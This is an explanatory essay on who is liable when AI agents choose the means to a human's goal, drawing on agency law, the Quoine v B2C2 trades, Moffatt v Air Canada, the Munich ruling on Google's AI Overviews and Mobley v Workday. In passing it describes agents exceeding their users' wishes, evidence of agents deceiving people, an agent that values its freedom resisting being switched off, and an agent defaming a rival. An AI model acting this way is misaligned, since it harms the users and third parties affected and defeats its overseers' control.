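# Liability, consent and duty of care when humans set goals and AI systems choose the means

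## Goals, means and the law of agency

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person, works out the steps towards it and carries them out, often by operating a web browser or other programs. When those steps cause a loss or an injury, a court may have to decide which person or company bears it. The closest existing body of law is the law of agency, which has long governed people who act through other people.

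In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that types, clicks and scrolls in a browser to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. Within weeks, Geoffrey Fowler of the Washington Post let it run some of his errands, and it bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) uses the purchase as an example of software going beyond its user's wishes.

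Fowler was the user and set the goal. OpenAI was both the developer, because it built the system, and the deployer, because it ran the system as a service for the public. These roles can belong to different companies, as when an airline puts another firm's chatbot on its website. The shop was a third party that filled the order but had no part in the arrangement between Fowler and OpenAI. No human in this group chose those eggs at that price.

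### Filling in an incomplete instruction

The standard statement of agency law in the United States is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and academics. It is not a statute, and each state has its own rules, but courts rely heavily on it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses its definition as a starting point. Under that definition, agency requires consent on both sides. One person, the principal, shows agreement that another person, the legal agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the legal agent must put the principal's interests first. Either of them may be an organisation (Kleinberger, 2011). A third party is usually involved too, since people mostly appoint legal agents to deal with other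 people.

A principal takes on help to avoid making every decision, and nobody can write down in advance every choice that a job will involve. The Restatement's drafters accepted that control would stay incomplete, because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands." They therefore required the legal agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants done, and in some circumstances to ask. However, an agent who checks every step saves the principal very little work.

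Actual authority covers what the principal told the legal agent to do. Implied authority, which Riedl and Desai treat as a part of actual authority, covers what that instruction reasonably includes but does not state. Riedl, a computer scientist, and Desai, a professor of business law, both at Georgia Tech, illustrate the rule with an errand. A principal tells a legal agent to send a document overnight, spend no more than $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m., but does not name a carrier. The US Postal Service offers $75 and UPS, a private carrier, offers $95. The legal agent picks UPS because the post has been unreliable lately. This choice would probably count as reasonable and authorised, because the price is under the limit and the reason is sensible. The principal bears the $20 difference in price. If the legal agent instead spends $150 and a court finds that this went beyond the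 authority given, the legal agent owes the principal the $50 above the limit.

The carrier has delivered the document and wants its $150, and it may not have known about the limit. Apparent authority protects such outsiders. If the principal's own words or conduct led the carrier reasonably to believe that the legal agent could place the order, the principal must honour it and then recover the $50 from the legal agent. A company that gives someone the title of purchasing manager creates that kind of belief among suppliers, whatever private cap it has set. The belief has to come from the principal, so a stranger who merely claims to speak for a company does not bind it. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces a related rule that covers people who never presented anyone as their agent. They can still be liable to someone who relied on a false belief in an agency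 if they carelessly caused the belief, or knew of it and took no reasonable steps to correct it.

A principal who approves an unauthorised act afterwards ratifies it, which makes the act binding as though the legal agent had had authority from the start. A principal can ratify in words or by behaviour, such as keeping and using goods that the legal agent had no authority to buy. The principal must know the material facts and accept the whole transaction. For example, someone who learns that a housekeeper paid $31.43 for eggs without authority, and then uses them, has a weak case for getting the money back.

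A legal agent's authority determines what the agent may do, and the agent's duties govern how it is done. The duty of care requires the care, competence and diligence that agents normally show in similar circumstances, and agents with special skills must meet the standard those skills imply. The duty of loyalty requires the legal agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. According to Kolt, it rules out taking a material benefit from the principal's transactions, helping the other side, competing with the principal, and using the principal's property or confidential information for anyone else's purposes. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a principal sends someone to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the buyer finds them for $9,000. The buyer may not bill the principal $10,000 and keep the difference, even though the principal never wrote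 that prohibition down. The duty is useful because it replaces a long list of instructions that no principal could finish writing. Legal agents must also volunteer facts that the principal would want to know, which partly makes up for the principal not being there to see what happens.

### When the agent harms someone else

A legal agent can also injure a stranger who never agreed to deal with the agent or the principal. Under section 2.04 of the Restatement, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that employees commit within the scope of their employment. This vicarious liability does not require any fault by the employer, so it applies even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee with great care. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, justifies the rule on the ground that someone who chooses to do business through others should bear the foreseeable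 consequences of that choice as well as enjoy its benefits.

A good deal of litigation is about where the scope of employment ends. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, an essay from a newsletter on AI policy, gives the example of someone hired to move old furniture to a storage shed. On the way, he stops to buy packing tape for the job and an unrelated lottery ticket, and during the stop he hits another car. Courts usually treat a small detour as part of the job, but the employer is not liable if the employee has gone on a "frolic", an errand of his own that serves no purpose of the employer's. Whether the stop for tape and a ticket counts as a frolic is arguable, whereas an afternoon at the racetrack clearly would.

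In 2000 the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin wrote that a computer might crash, but outside science fiction it would not go off on a frolic of its own. Kolt quotes the remark and notes that it came decades before the current technology. It no longer holds in one respect, since AI agents do take steps that their users would never have approved. But the frolic doctrine depends on whose purpose the employee was serving, and it is hard to say whose purpose a program serves when it pursues its user's goal in a bizarre way.

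Vicarious liability generally covers employees but not independent contractors, who control their own work. A householder who hires a roofing firm, for example, is not usually liable for the roofers' negligence. Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that courts distinguish employees from contractors by looking at the contract and the control the principal exercised. A principal is still liable for their own negligence if they picked an obviously unfit contractor or failed to supervise one who needed it. Some duties are also non-delegable, meaning they stay with their holder whoever does the work. An employer who must provide a safe workplace cannot avoid liability to an injured worker by blaming the contractor who serviced the machine.

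The helper is also personally liable for the torts he commits, whether or not he has an employer. A person injured by a human helper therefore nearly always has somebody to sue, though the defendant may be unable to pay.

### Where the analogy fails

The Restatement's definition does not fit when the helper is software, because a principal or a legal agent must be a person, as Powell explains in a 2020 article on autonomous systems. The Restatement's commentary classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt finds that position less settled than it looks, because the commentary qualifies it with the words "at present", cites only one article in support, and omits earlier scholarship on the other side. John Fischer had argued in the 1990s that where a principal uses a computer in the same manner as a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Anthony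 Bellia replied in 2001 that a relationship with a program would not be recognisable as agency. Samir Chopra and Laurence White have suggested that the case for applying agency law is stronger the more autonomous the software is. Kolt uses the vocabulary of agency law to describe what can go wrong, without deciding whether its rules apply directly.

Consent is the most obvious element of agency missing when the agent is an AI system. A human agent agrees to accept the principal's control, along with the duties and the risk of having to pay that come with it, whereas software does not agree to anything. Gabison and Xian argue that, without the agent's consent, the companies that supply the software may face liabilities they have not considered.

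*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, points out that AI systems cannot form agreements, hold property or forfeit a licence. Programming software to behave dutifully does not put it under a legal duty. In the courier example, the person who overspent was liable for the $50. An AI system has no money to pay it, so the loss stays with the user unless some other rule moves it to the deployer or the developer.

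It is also unclear who the principal is. A human helper normally takes instructions from one person or firm. *Agents Aren't Agents* lists several sources of control over an AI agent: the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it and writes its standing instructions, the company that builds a product around it with its own prompts and tools, and the user. If a traveller tells Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a flight from San Francisco to Seattle for under $300, then on the paper's analysis the traveller is at best a third party dealing with the airline through its software, though they may feel like a principal giving orders. If a literary agency assigned AI agents to pitch its authors' manuscripts, the author would be the principal and the agency, not the program, would be the legal agent. The user's legal position can therefore differ even when the software appears to behave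 the same way. With so many companies giving instructions, the software may also end up serving its provider instead of its user.

Much of agency law deters bad conduct by threatening agents with sanctions, which software does not fear. Kolt's central argument is that the three usual ways of disciplining legal agents work badly on AI agents.

- **Incentives.** Firms tie a manager's pay to results so that self-interest pulls in the principal's direction. An AI agent has no use for a bonus. Engineers could perhaps build in a concern for the system's own resources, but then, as the philosopher Matthew Oliver has argued, they would have created the very conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt adds that incentives often aim at the wrong problem, because many failures of AI agents are failures of competence. A customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar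 case is not shirking.
- **Monitoring.** Watching any helper is costly, and principals often lack the skill to judge the work. AI agents add speed, scale and steps that no human would have thought to look for. The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price see a basic circularity in relying on humans to check systems whose purpose is to outdo humans. Other AI agents could do the watching, but they are open to the same faults.
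- **Enforcement.** A principal can dismiss a legal agent, a court can impose penalties, and a bad reputation does the rest. Switching off an AI agent may be expensive where a business depends on it, and fines, prison and disgrace mean nothing to it. If developers made the system value its own freedom, it would have a reason to resist the switch.

"Competence, not motivation" describes many failures of AI agents, but not all. Kolt reports limited but growing evidence that these agents pursue something like self-interest, and he cites research on systems that deceive people. He also notes that software is easier to monitor in some ways, since it can keep a detailed record of everything it does and researchers can run experiments on it that nobody could run on an employee. I think the point about deterrence still holds, because a threat has no effect on the program and so has to reach a person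 or a company.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think that searching for a threat is a mistake. They regard AI agents as "fundamentally software" and would use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, which engineers can then prevent by their own methods. They emphasise the application programming interface, or API, the fixed set of requests that one program will accept from another. An AI agent that buys things has to go through such interfaces, and the company at the other end decides what they allow. A payment interface that rejected any charge above $100 would stop the $150 courier order before anyone owed anyone $50, which a lawsuit cannot do. But a fixed limit covers only what somebody anticipated. In their earlier paper, Desai and Riedl concede that the right price for eggs is not obvious just after an outbreak of bird flu, when the choice is between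 paying a great deal and going without a staple. That is a question of implied authority, and it requires judgement from the person or AI agent doing the shopping.

Nearly all of these arguments come from English-speaking legal systems. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers and found that the work on principals and agents relies heavily on common law, the judge-made tradition of England and the United States, and leaves out religious law, customary law and the civil-law systems of continental Europe, Latin America and French-speaking Africa. Their search used English phrases such as "agentic AI governance", so it may have missed some civil-law writing. The omission still matters because the liability rules differ. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, an employer can escape liability for a helper's wrong by proving care in selection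 and supervision, a defence that an American employer does not have. French law holds people liable for things in their keeping as well as for their employees, so a French court could hold the keeper of a harmful machine liable without asking whether the machine resembles an employee.

### Tool or employee

Two starting points compete in the common-law literature. On the tool view, an AI agent is an instrument, and whatever it does is the act of the person using it. Hyperdimensional argues that users answer for what the model says and does on their behalf, including crimes, unless it wildly exceeds the scope of its "employment". The user agreement, the developer's standing instructions and the user's own prompts together define that scope. The essay, written by a non-lawyer, calls its proposal speculative but points out that courts have already treated web-scraping and trading bots as tools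 of their owners. Users are responsible even if they don't understand how the tool works, just as a driver who misuses cruise control is at fault in the crash without knowing how cruise control works.

Holding users liable stops them from blaming the machine, but they may be the people least able to prevent the harm. Gabison and Xian observe that users are often badly placed to spot a defect in an AI agent and may be unable to change how it works even if they do. That is a reason to treat the system as a defective product and hold its maker strictly liable, even if the maker took reasonable care. Makers respond that they cannot foresee every way customers will use a general-purpose system.

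The employee view holds that an AI agent is better compared to a worker with discretion, and that the person or company behind it should be liable for it as an employer would be. Raji and Bashir summarise Anat Lior's 2020 argument for this view as finding the principal by asking who was involved, who supervised and who could directly control the system, allowing for several principals at once, and holding them strictly liable. Gabison and Xian argue for a milder version. They say that as an AI agent becomes more autonomous, it becomes more like a service and less like goods, and that a negligence rule with possible vicarious liability may fit services better.

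The employee view has a technical problem, because an employer is vicariously liable for an employee's tort and a program cannot commit a tort in the ordinary sense. A court would have to compare the program's conduct with what a careful human would have done in the same job. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt cites, favour objective standards of this sort because they think nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

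The test of control is a worse problem. Principals are usually liable for helpers they control and often not for those they leave to work independently. Oliver, quoted by Kolt, warns that applying this test mechanically to AI agents would reward operators for failing to control their programs, because more autonomy would mean less liability. Kolt would instead ask which of the companies and people involved could have prevented the harm and which has the resources to repair it. He also sees promise in the rule on negligent selection, training and supervision, because it covers decisions that developers and deployers make long before anything goes wrong. He is less sure about the rule's limit to foreseeable harm, given how unpredictable these systems are.

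The two views give different results for the $150 courier order. If the software is a tool, the user in effect placed the order and must pay all of it, unless going $50 over a stated limit counts as a wild excess, which seems unlikely. If the software is like an employee, a court must first decide who the employer is. If it is the user, the user must pay the carrier and is left with a claim against a program that has no money. If it is the company that deployed the AI agent, the company bears the extra $50.

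Liability is harder to assign when the harm falls on a stranger. Suppose that an AI agent, told to raise a shop's sales, publishes false statements about a rival. The user did not ask for them and may have had no reason to expect them, the developer has never heard of either shop, and the software itself cannot owe anything. Writers on the subject call this a responsibility gap, meaning that no human seems to meet the usual conditions of blame or liability for the harm. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan contrasts AI agents with corporations, Hindu idols and other non-human legal persons, all of which have acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position. When it does have one, the size of the gap depends on which liability rule a court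 applies. Vicarious and strict liability do not require blame, so either could make someone pay for the false statements, but that person might have had no say in the choice that caused the harm.

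## When a trading program or a chatbot binds its owner

Companies have let computers make contracts and answer customers for decades, so courts and legislatures had to decide who was responsible well before AI agents arrived. They have mostly refused to recognise a responsibility gap. When a program agrees to a price or makes a statement, the law generally treats it as the act of the person or company using the program, even if no human saw it beforehand. Disputes are harder when they involve the law of mistake, which can release people from a contract but depends on what someone knew at the time.

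### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether to uphold thirteen trades that computers had made with each other around midnight on 19 April 2017. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. B2C2, an English company, was a market maker there, continually offering both to buy and to sell and earning the difference between the two prices. Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had designed nearly all of its software, which ran with very little human attention.

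Boonen's program set its prices through a chain of calculations that began with the twenty best orders on the exchange. With too few orders, the first calculation would have had no input and the whole chain would have failed, so Boonen gave the program an artificial price to fall back on. For sales of ether, he settled on 10 bitcoin per ether, after trying "a very high number" and then 50. The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

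By its own estimate, Quoine also did about 98% of the market making on its exchange. On 13 April its staff changed the passwords on several critical systems but overlooked the program that fetched prices from other exchanges. That program stopped placing new orders, and no warning appeared because the alert for such failures was off. The existing orders ran out over the next six days.

By the night of 19 April, so few orders remained that Quoine's system wrongly classed two customers who had borrowed ether from Quoine, a firm called Pulsar and a trader named Yu Tomita, as unable to repay. The system automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which by then was Boonen's fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which would have sold for roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange had no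 check on whether a customer could cover such a purchase, so Pulsar's balance went far below zero.

At 6.15 the next morning, Boonen sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine's chief technical officer thought the prices were highly abnormal and, with strong encouragement from Pulsar, cancelled the trades and reversed the payments, and B2C2 sued.

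Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". A separate risk statement on its website warned that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the Singapore Court of Appeal held that Quoine had not given traders enough notice for that warning to become part of the contract. Its main remaining defence was that the two customers had bought by mistake.

### What the programmer knew

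Under Singapore law, one side's mistake about a fundamental term can undo a contract in two situations. If the other side actually knew of the mistake, the contract is void. If the other side ought to have known and also behaved unconscionably, a court may use its more flexible equitable powers to set the contract aside. Both rules depend on the state of mind of the party that gained from the mistake. At midnight on 19 April, nobody at B2C2 was thinking about these trades. In a commentary that the judges quoted, the academics Low and Mik pointed out that a court which looked only at that moment would let any trader escape the doctrine of mistake by automating.

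Four of the five judges, led by Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, instead examined the programmer's state of mind. Boonen's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour could be traced to his instructions. The majority asked whether he knew or should have known, when he wrote the fallback price, that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They also counted anything that he or another person running the program learned before the trade. Otherwise a trader could discover a fault, leave the program running to exploit it and still claim ignorance.

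The trial judge found that Boonen added the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price and had not considered in any detail how such a trade might happen. He did not learn of the failure at Quoine until the next morning, so his email was evidence only of what he thought after the contracts existed. The Singapore Court of Appeal accepted these findings, so the defence failed.

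The majority also doubted that the customers' mistake was about the terms of the contract, as the law requires. Under *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats believing them to be old, a false belief about the goods does not by itself undo a sale. In the majority's view, Pulsar's mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly. Quoine was therefore liable to B2C2 for breach of contract, with the amount left to a later hearing.

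Quoine had asked the judges to consider whether the traders would have agreed to the deal if they had met on the floor of an exchange just before it. The majority called this artificial, because the traders had chosen to deal through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results. On this view, the customers consented earlier, when they accepted a system that would buy for them at the best available price.

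Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades because any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that only a serious malfunction could explain them, as Boonen did when he looked. Mance objected that the majority's test required Boonen either to have foreseen the events of one particular night or to have believed that no genuine trade could ever happen at his fallback price. In an ordinary case of mistake, a court considers the state of the market when the parties made the contract. Mance saw no reason to do otherwise when the parties used computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords". He also gave the example of a mouse eating the cable that connected the exchange to its source of prices. Nobody would have been careless, but a court would still have to decide whether the trades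 could be reversed.

Mance has the stronger argument about fairness, since B2C2 gained some 3,080 bitcoin that it had never expected to earn, but his rule is harder to apply. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of that bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance answered that a court could refuse to undo a contract where doing so would hurt an innocent later buyer. A price 250 times the market rate is also an easy case. At three times the market rate, it might be hard to tell an error from a panic, and traders would not know whether their contracts stood until a judge ruled. The majority's rule avoids much of that uncertainty, and in this case it left the loss with the company whose staff had caused the failure.

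### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority confined its test to deterministic programs. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly where a computer using artificial intelligence could be said to have "a mind of its own".

If B2C2 had told an AI agent to make money as a market maker, and the agent had arrived at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin by itself, Boonen would have set the goal but no human would have chosen the price. The engineers who trained the underlying model would probably work for another company and would never have thought about ether prices on a small exchange in Singapore. A court that asked what they knew when they trained it would nearly always find that they knew nothing relevant, and the defence of mistake would fail however obvious the error was.

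Part of the test would still work, because what the person running the program learned before the contract does not depend on who wrote the pricing rule. A user who reads the AI agent's log, sees that it is profiting from other people's errors and lets it continue could not plead ignorance. Unfortunately, this rewards users who never read the log. The Singapore Court of Appeal said that shutting one's eyes to the obvious counts as actual knowledge, but that applies only to a user who already has reason to be suspicious.

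Unlike Boonen's program, an AI agent could also generate a note that a price is almost certainly an error and then accept the price anyway. If a human employee did this, agency law would normally treat the employer as knowing what the employee knew. That rule does not apply if the software is merely a tool, because a tool has no knowledge to attribute to its owner. Mance's test avoids the problem because it requires no programmer and depends only on what a reasonable trader would have thought of the transaction. Although he was writing about a mechanical program, his approach fits AI agents better than the majority's.

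### Legislation on automated contracts

In the United States, legislation allows two programs to make a contract. Every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute, as the law firm Proskauer notes in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is a program that someone uses to start or answer a transaction without human review. The drafters' official comments describe it as a tool of the person who uses it, and it is not a legal agent despite its name.

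A machine cannot intend to make a contract, so the drafters located the intention in "the programing and use of the machine." They had in mind a carmaker whose computer orders parts when stock runs low and a supplier whose computer confirms the order, both within preset limits. They also foresaw that software might one day learn from experience and rewrite its own instructions, and wrote that courts could then interpret the definition to take account of the new abilities.

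Operator's purchase of eggs for Geoffrey Fowler appears to fit section 14, assuming the shop's system accepted the order automatically. It is less clear whose tool Operator was. The comments on section 9 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* attribute a program's acts to "the person operating or programing the machine", and in the carmaker example the same company does both. OpenAI programmed Operator, but either OpenAI or Fowler could be described as operating it.

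Under Section 10, a person who mistakenly orders 1,000 widgets instead of 100 from a seller's automated system can escape the order if the system gave no opportunity to correct the mistake. The buyer must tell the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller cannot exclude this right in its terms, so it has a reason to add a confirmation screen.

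However, the right covers only errors that a human makes when dealing with someone else's program. If the buyer's own AI agent mistakenly orders 1,000 widgets, the comments class the problem as a system error and leave it to the parties' agreed security procedures or the general law of mistake. The confirmation screen is also much less useful when the AI agent that made the error clicks through it.

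The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) addressed such systems in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 for countries to enact if they wish. It published the text with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law expressly covers non-deterministic systems and was written for a market in which businesses use software that other companies design and operate. Under article 7, the parties can agree on who an automated action is attributed to. Otherwise, it is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose.

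According to the guide, that means the person with the strongest link to the action. A court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited, along with the nature of the contract and the customs of the trade. The person need not have known about the individual steps, and cannot disown the action merely because it was unexpected. On this test Fowler was probably the buyer of the eggs, since he asked for them and received them. The Model Law leaves any claim he had against OpenAI to other rules.

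A party may still be able to undo a contract after a system's action is attributed to it. Article 8, which countries may leave out, lets the party disown an action if the party could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the party did not expect it. Participants in the drafting described an unexpected action as one that, if the party had known of it, would have led the party to refuse the contract or accept it only on fundamentally different terms. The article applies even if the system worked as its designers intended.

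Fowler would probably fail on the second condition, because a shop that sells a dozen expensive eggs has little reason to think the buyer did not want them. The thirteen cryptocurrency trades are harder. Quoine's customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, but nobody at B2C2 was watching when the trades took place. The second condition depends on what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known. The result is much the same as the majority's if that person is asleep while the program trades, and close to Mance's if the person can see the trade and the market. UNCITRAL considered a separate rule for establishing a party's state of mind, perhaps from the system's design and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation, but left the question to judges.

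The parties can also override Article 8 by agreement, for example through an exchange's rules for reversing erroneous trades. Mance accepted that Quoine could have dealt with the problem through properly drafted terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers model terms for business contracts, drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them as of the May 2026 version. Leaving the matter to contract works best between firms that can negotiate. A consumer generally has to accept the seller's terms, and an AI agent may accept them without the consumer seeing them.

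### Statements to customers

A company can also become liable for what its software tells people. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, was looking for a flight to Toronto on Air Canada's website. According to Hong and Foster, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, the site's chatbot said that customers could apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare before the flight or within 90 days after it. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund a few days later.

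Air Canada refused Moffatt's application because it did not allow applications after travel. According to Business Law Today, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had also linked to the page with the correct policy. Moffatt then asked British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, for $880, the difference between the two fares, according to Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability*.

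Air Canada's best-known argument was that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives including a chatbot". *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024) reproduces the reply of tribunal member Christopher Rivers, who noted that the airline had not explained why it believed this. He took the airline to be treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity" that answered for itself, and called that "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", he wrote, and the airline was responsible for what appeared there. The separate legal person is therefore Rivers's interpretation of a brief and poorly explained defence. Read literally, the airline's argument went further and would have excused companies from liability for statements by their human staff as well.

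In February 2024 Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers careless false statements on which someone reasonably relies. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that Rivers found Air Canada owed a duty of care to people using the chatbot and "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". The chatbot's words counted as the airline's own, but Moffatt won because the airline had been careless about their accuracy, so a company that tested its chatbot thoroughly and still got an occasional wrong answer might have a defence. That defence would be weaker if the customer relied instead on apparent authority, arguing that the company had presented the chatbot as able to state its rules, because that claim does not depend on carelessness.

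The decision carries little weight as precedent. In a message to other legal academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the decision a low-level ruling that analysed the problem only superficially, though he expected many similar cases. Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), regards the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The outcome would probably have been the same if an employee had typed the wrong deadline on a web page.

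### Statements about strangers

Moffatt was a customer who had chosen to use the website, whereas the publishers who sued Google in Munich were complaining about what its software had shown other people. Some of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, had wrongly linked the two publishers to scams. According to Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, one summary described a publisher as running subscription scams and operating under shifting names. The court found that Google's system had confused the publishers with other, disreputable companies.

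On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court held Google directly liable and issued an interim injunction against repeating the claims. Search engines in Germany have long had a defence that they merely point to other people's content. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons for not extending this defence to the summaries: they were in Google's own words, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them as ordinary search results would have left the victims with no legal remedy. The last reason amounts to a refusal to accept a responsibility gap, since no website had made the false claims and nobody would have been liable for them if Google was not.

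The court rejected Google's argument that users could check the summaries themselves, The Decoder reports in *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Air Canada had made a similar argument about its link to the correct policy. The argument is weaker in the German case because when readers don't check, the harm falls on the publishers, who cannot make them do so. After the ruling, Google said that its summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that the false claims appeared in none of the sources.

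The injunction carries fines of up to €250,000 per violation but awards the publishers no compensation. Under German law, a court can order someone to stop making a false statement without proof of fault, but damages usually require intent or negligence. The ruling leaves open how much care Google must take with its summaries to avoid paying damages for harm they cause. In mid-June, Google was preparing to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

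Even if the ruling survives, it concerns a company that built the system, ran it and published the results on its own pages. Those roles are divided when a shop's AI agent spreads falsehoods about a rival, since the claims may appear under the shop's name but another company's model composes them. The Munich court emphasized whose words they are, and here they could be attributed to either company.

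## Hiring software as the employer's agent

In hiring, the employer sets the goal of finding suitable candidates, and another company usually supplies the software that determines how to find them. The software may compare each application with the job posting and then score, rank or reject the applicant. It may reject older people more often than younger ones even if the employer never asked for that and the vendor didn't know about the vacancy. *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in the federal court for the Northern District of California, concerns whether applicants can hold the vendor liable as the employers' legal agent.

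### More than a hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. By his account, he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday, which sells personnel software, and none hired him. The US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out his allegations in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection by 1:50. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

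In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but none of the employers. A suit against one employer would have rested on a single rejection, which might have had many causes. The rejections all had Workday in common, and Judge Rita Lin accepted that this helped make his claim plausible.

Mobley and the people who have since joined him allege that one of Workday's tools trains on a company's current staff and so favours people who resemble them, and that it recommends fewer candidates like those the employer has passed over before. This could happen even if a résumé does not state an applicant's race or age, because the college and year of graduation may hint at both. Workday told HR Dive (2026) that it does not train its tools to use or even identify such characteristics. That is only a partial answer, because a program can put older applicants at a disadvantage by giving weight to something that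 correlates with age.

The surviving federal claims allege disparate impact. Under this doctrine, a hiring practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group much more than others, even if nobody intended that. The plaintiff has to identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. An employer can defeat an age claim if the practice rested on a reasonable factor other than age. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because nothing in his complaint suggested that Workday wanted the result, and knowledge alone would not have been enough. Disparate impact suits automated decisions well because a court does not have to establish anyone's state of mind, which was the obstacle in the Singapore cryptocurrency case.

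### Delegating a function

Workday argued that discrimination law did not cover it because it was a software vendor, but Lin rejected that argument in July 2024. The three federal statutes that Mobley relies on define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. Appeals courts elsewhere in the country had held that a third party becomes such an agent if an employer hands it a function that employers traditionally perform. Deciding whom to reject and whom to interview is one of those functions, since the statutes exist partly to stop employers from refusing to hire people on prohibited grounds. If Mobley's allegations were true, Workday's customers had handed it that function, because its software was "participating in the decision-making process" and did not simply apply the employers' criteria.

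Lin thought it did not matter that a machine did the work. She relied on a 1982 case about a company that administered an employer's retirement benefits with mortality tables that gave men higher payments than women. The appeals court held the company liable without asking how it calculated the payments. Lin reasoned that if software were exempt, the company could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that made the same calculation.

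The legal agent in this analysis is Workday, the company. The employers are its principals and the applicants are third parties. The 2024 order contains the phrase "an automated agent", but Lin gave the program no legal status of its own. The program's functions matter because they show what work Workday has taken on. Since the agent is a company, the usual difficulty that software cannot be a legal agent does not arise. Agency mostly serves to make a principal liable for what an agent did, whereas these statutes make the agent liable in its own right.

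Lin used the example of a spreadsheet to show the limits of a vendor's liability. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and filters out everyone over forty, that is blatant discrimination, but the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the employer chose the criterion and the program only carried it out. The same is true of the email provider that delivers the rejections.

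At the other extreme, an employer might ask a system for good sales staff and let it decide what makes someone good, reject everyone else and send the emails. The employer has then delegated all of the screening, and the vendor is its agent under Lin's test. But automatic rejection alone doesn't make the vendor an agent. In a 2025 brief, Workday explained that a customer can set its software to reject everyone who is unwilling to relocate, immediately and without human review. The software is still working like the spreadsheet, because the customer chose that condition.

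Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that someone with a "low" score could qualify as having been denied a recommendation, even if a recruiter made the final decision. The test therefore depends much more on who chose the criteria than on who made the final decision.

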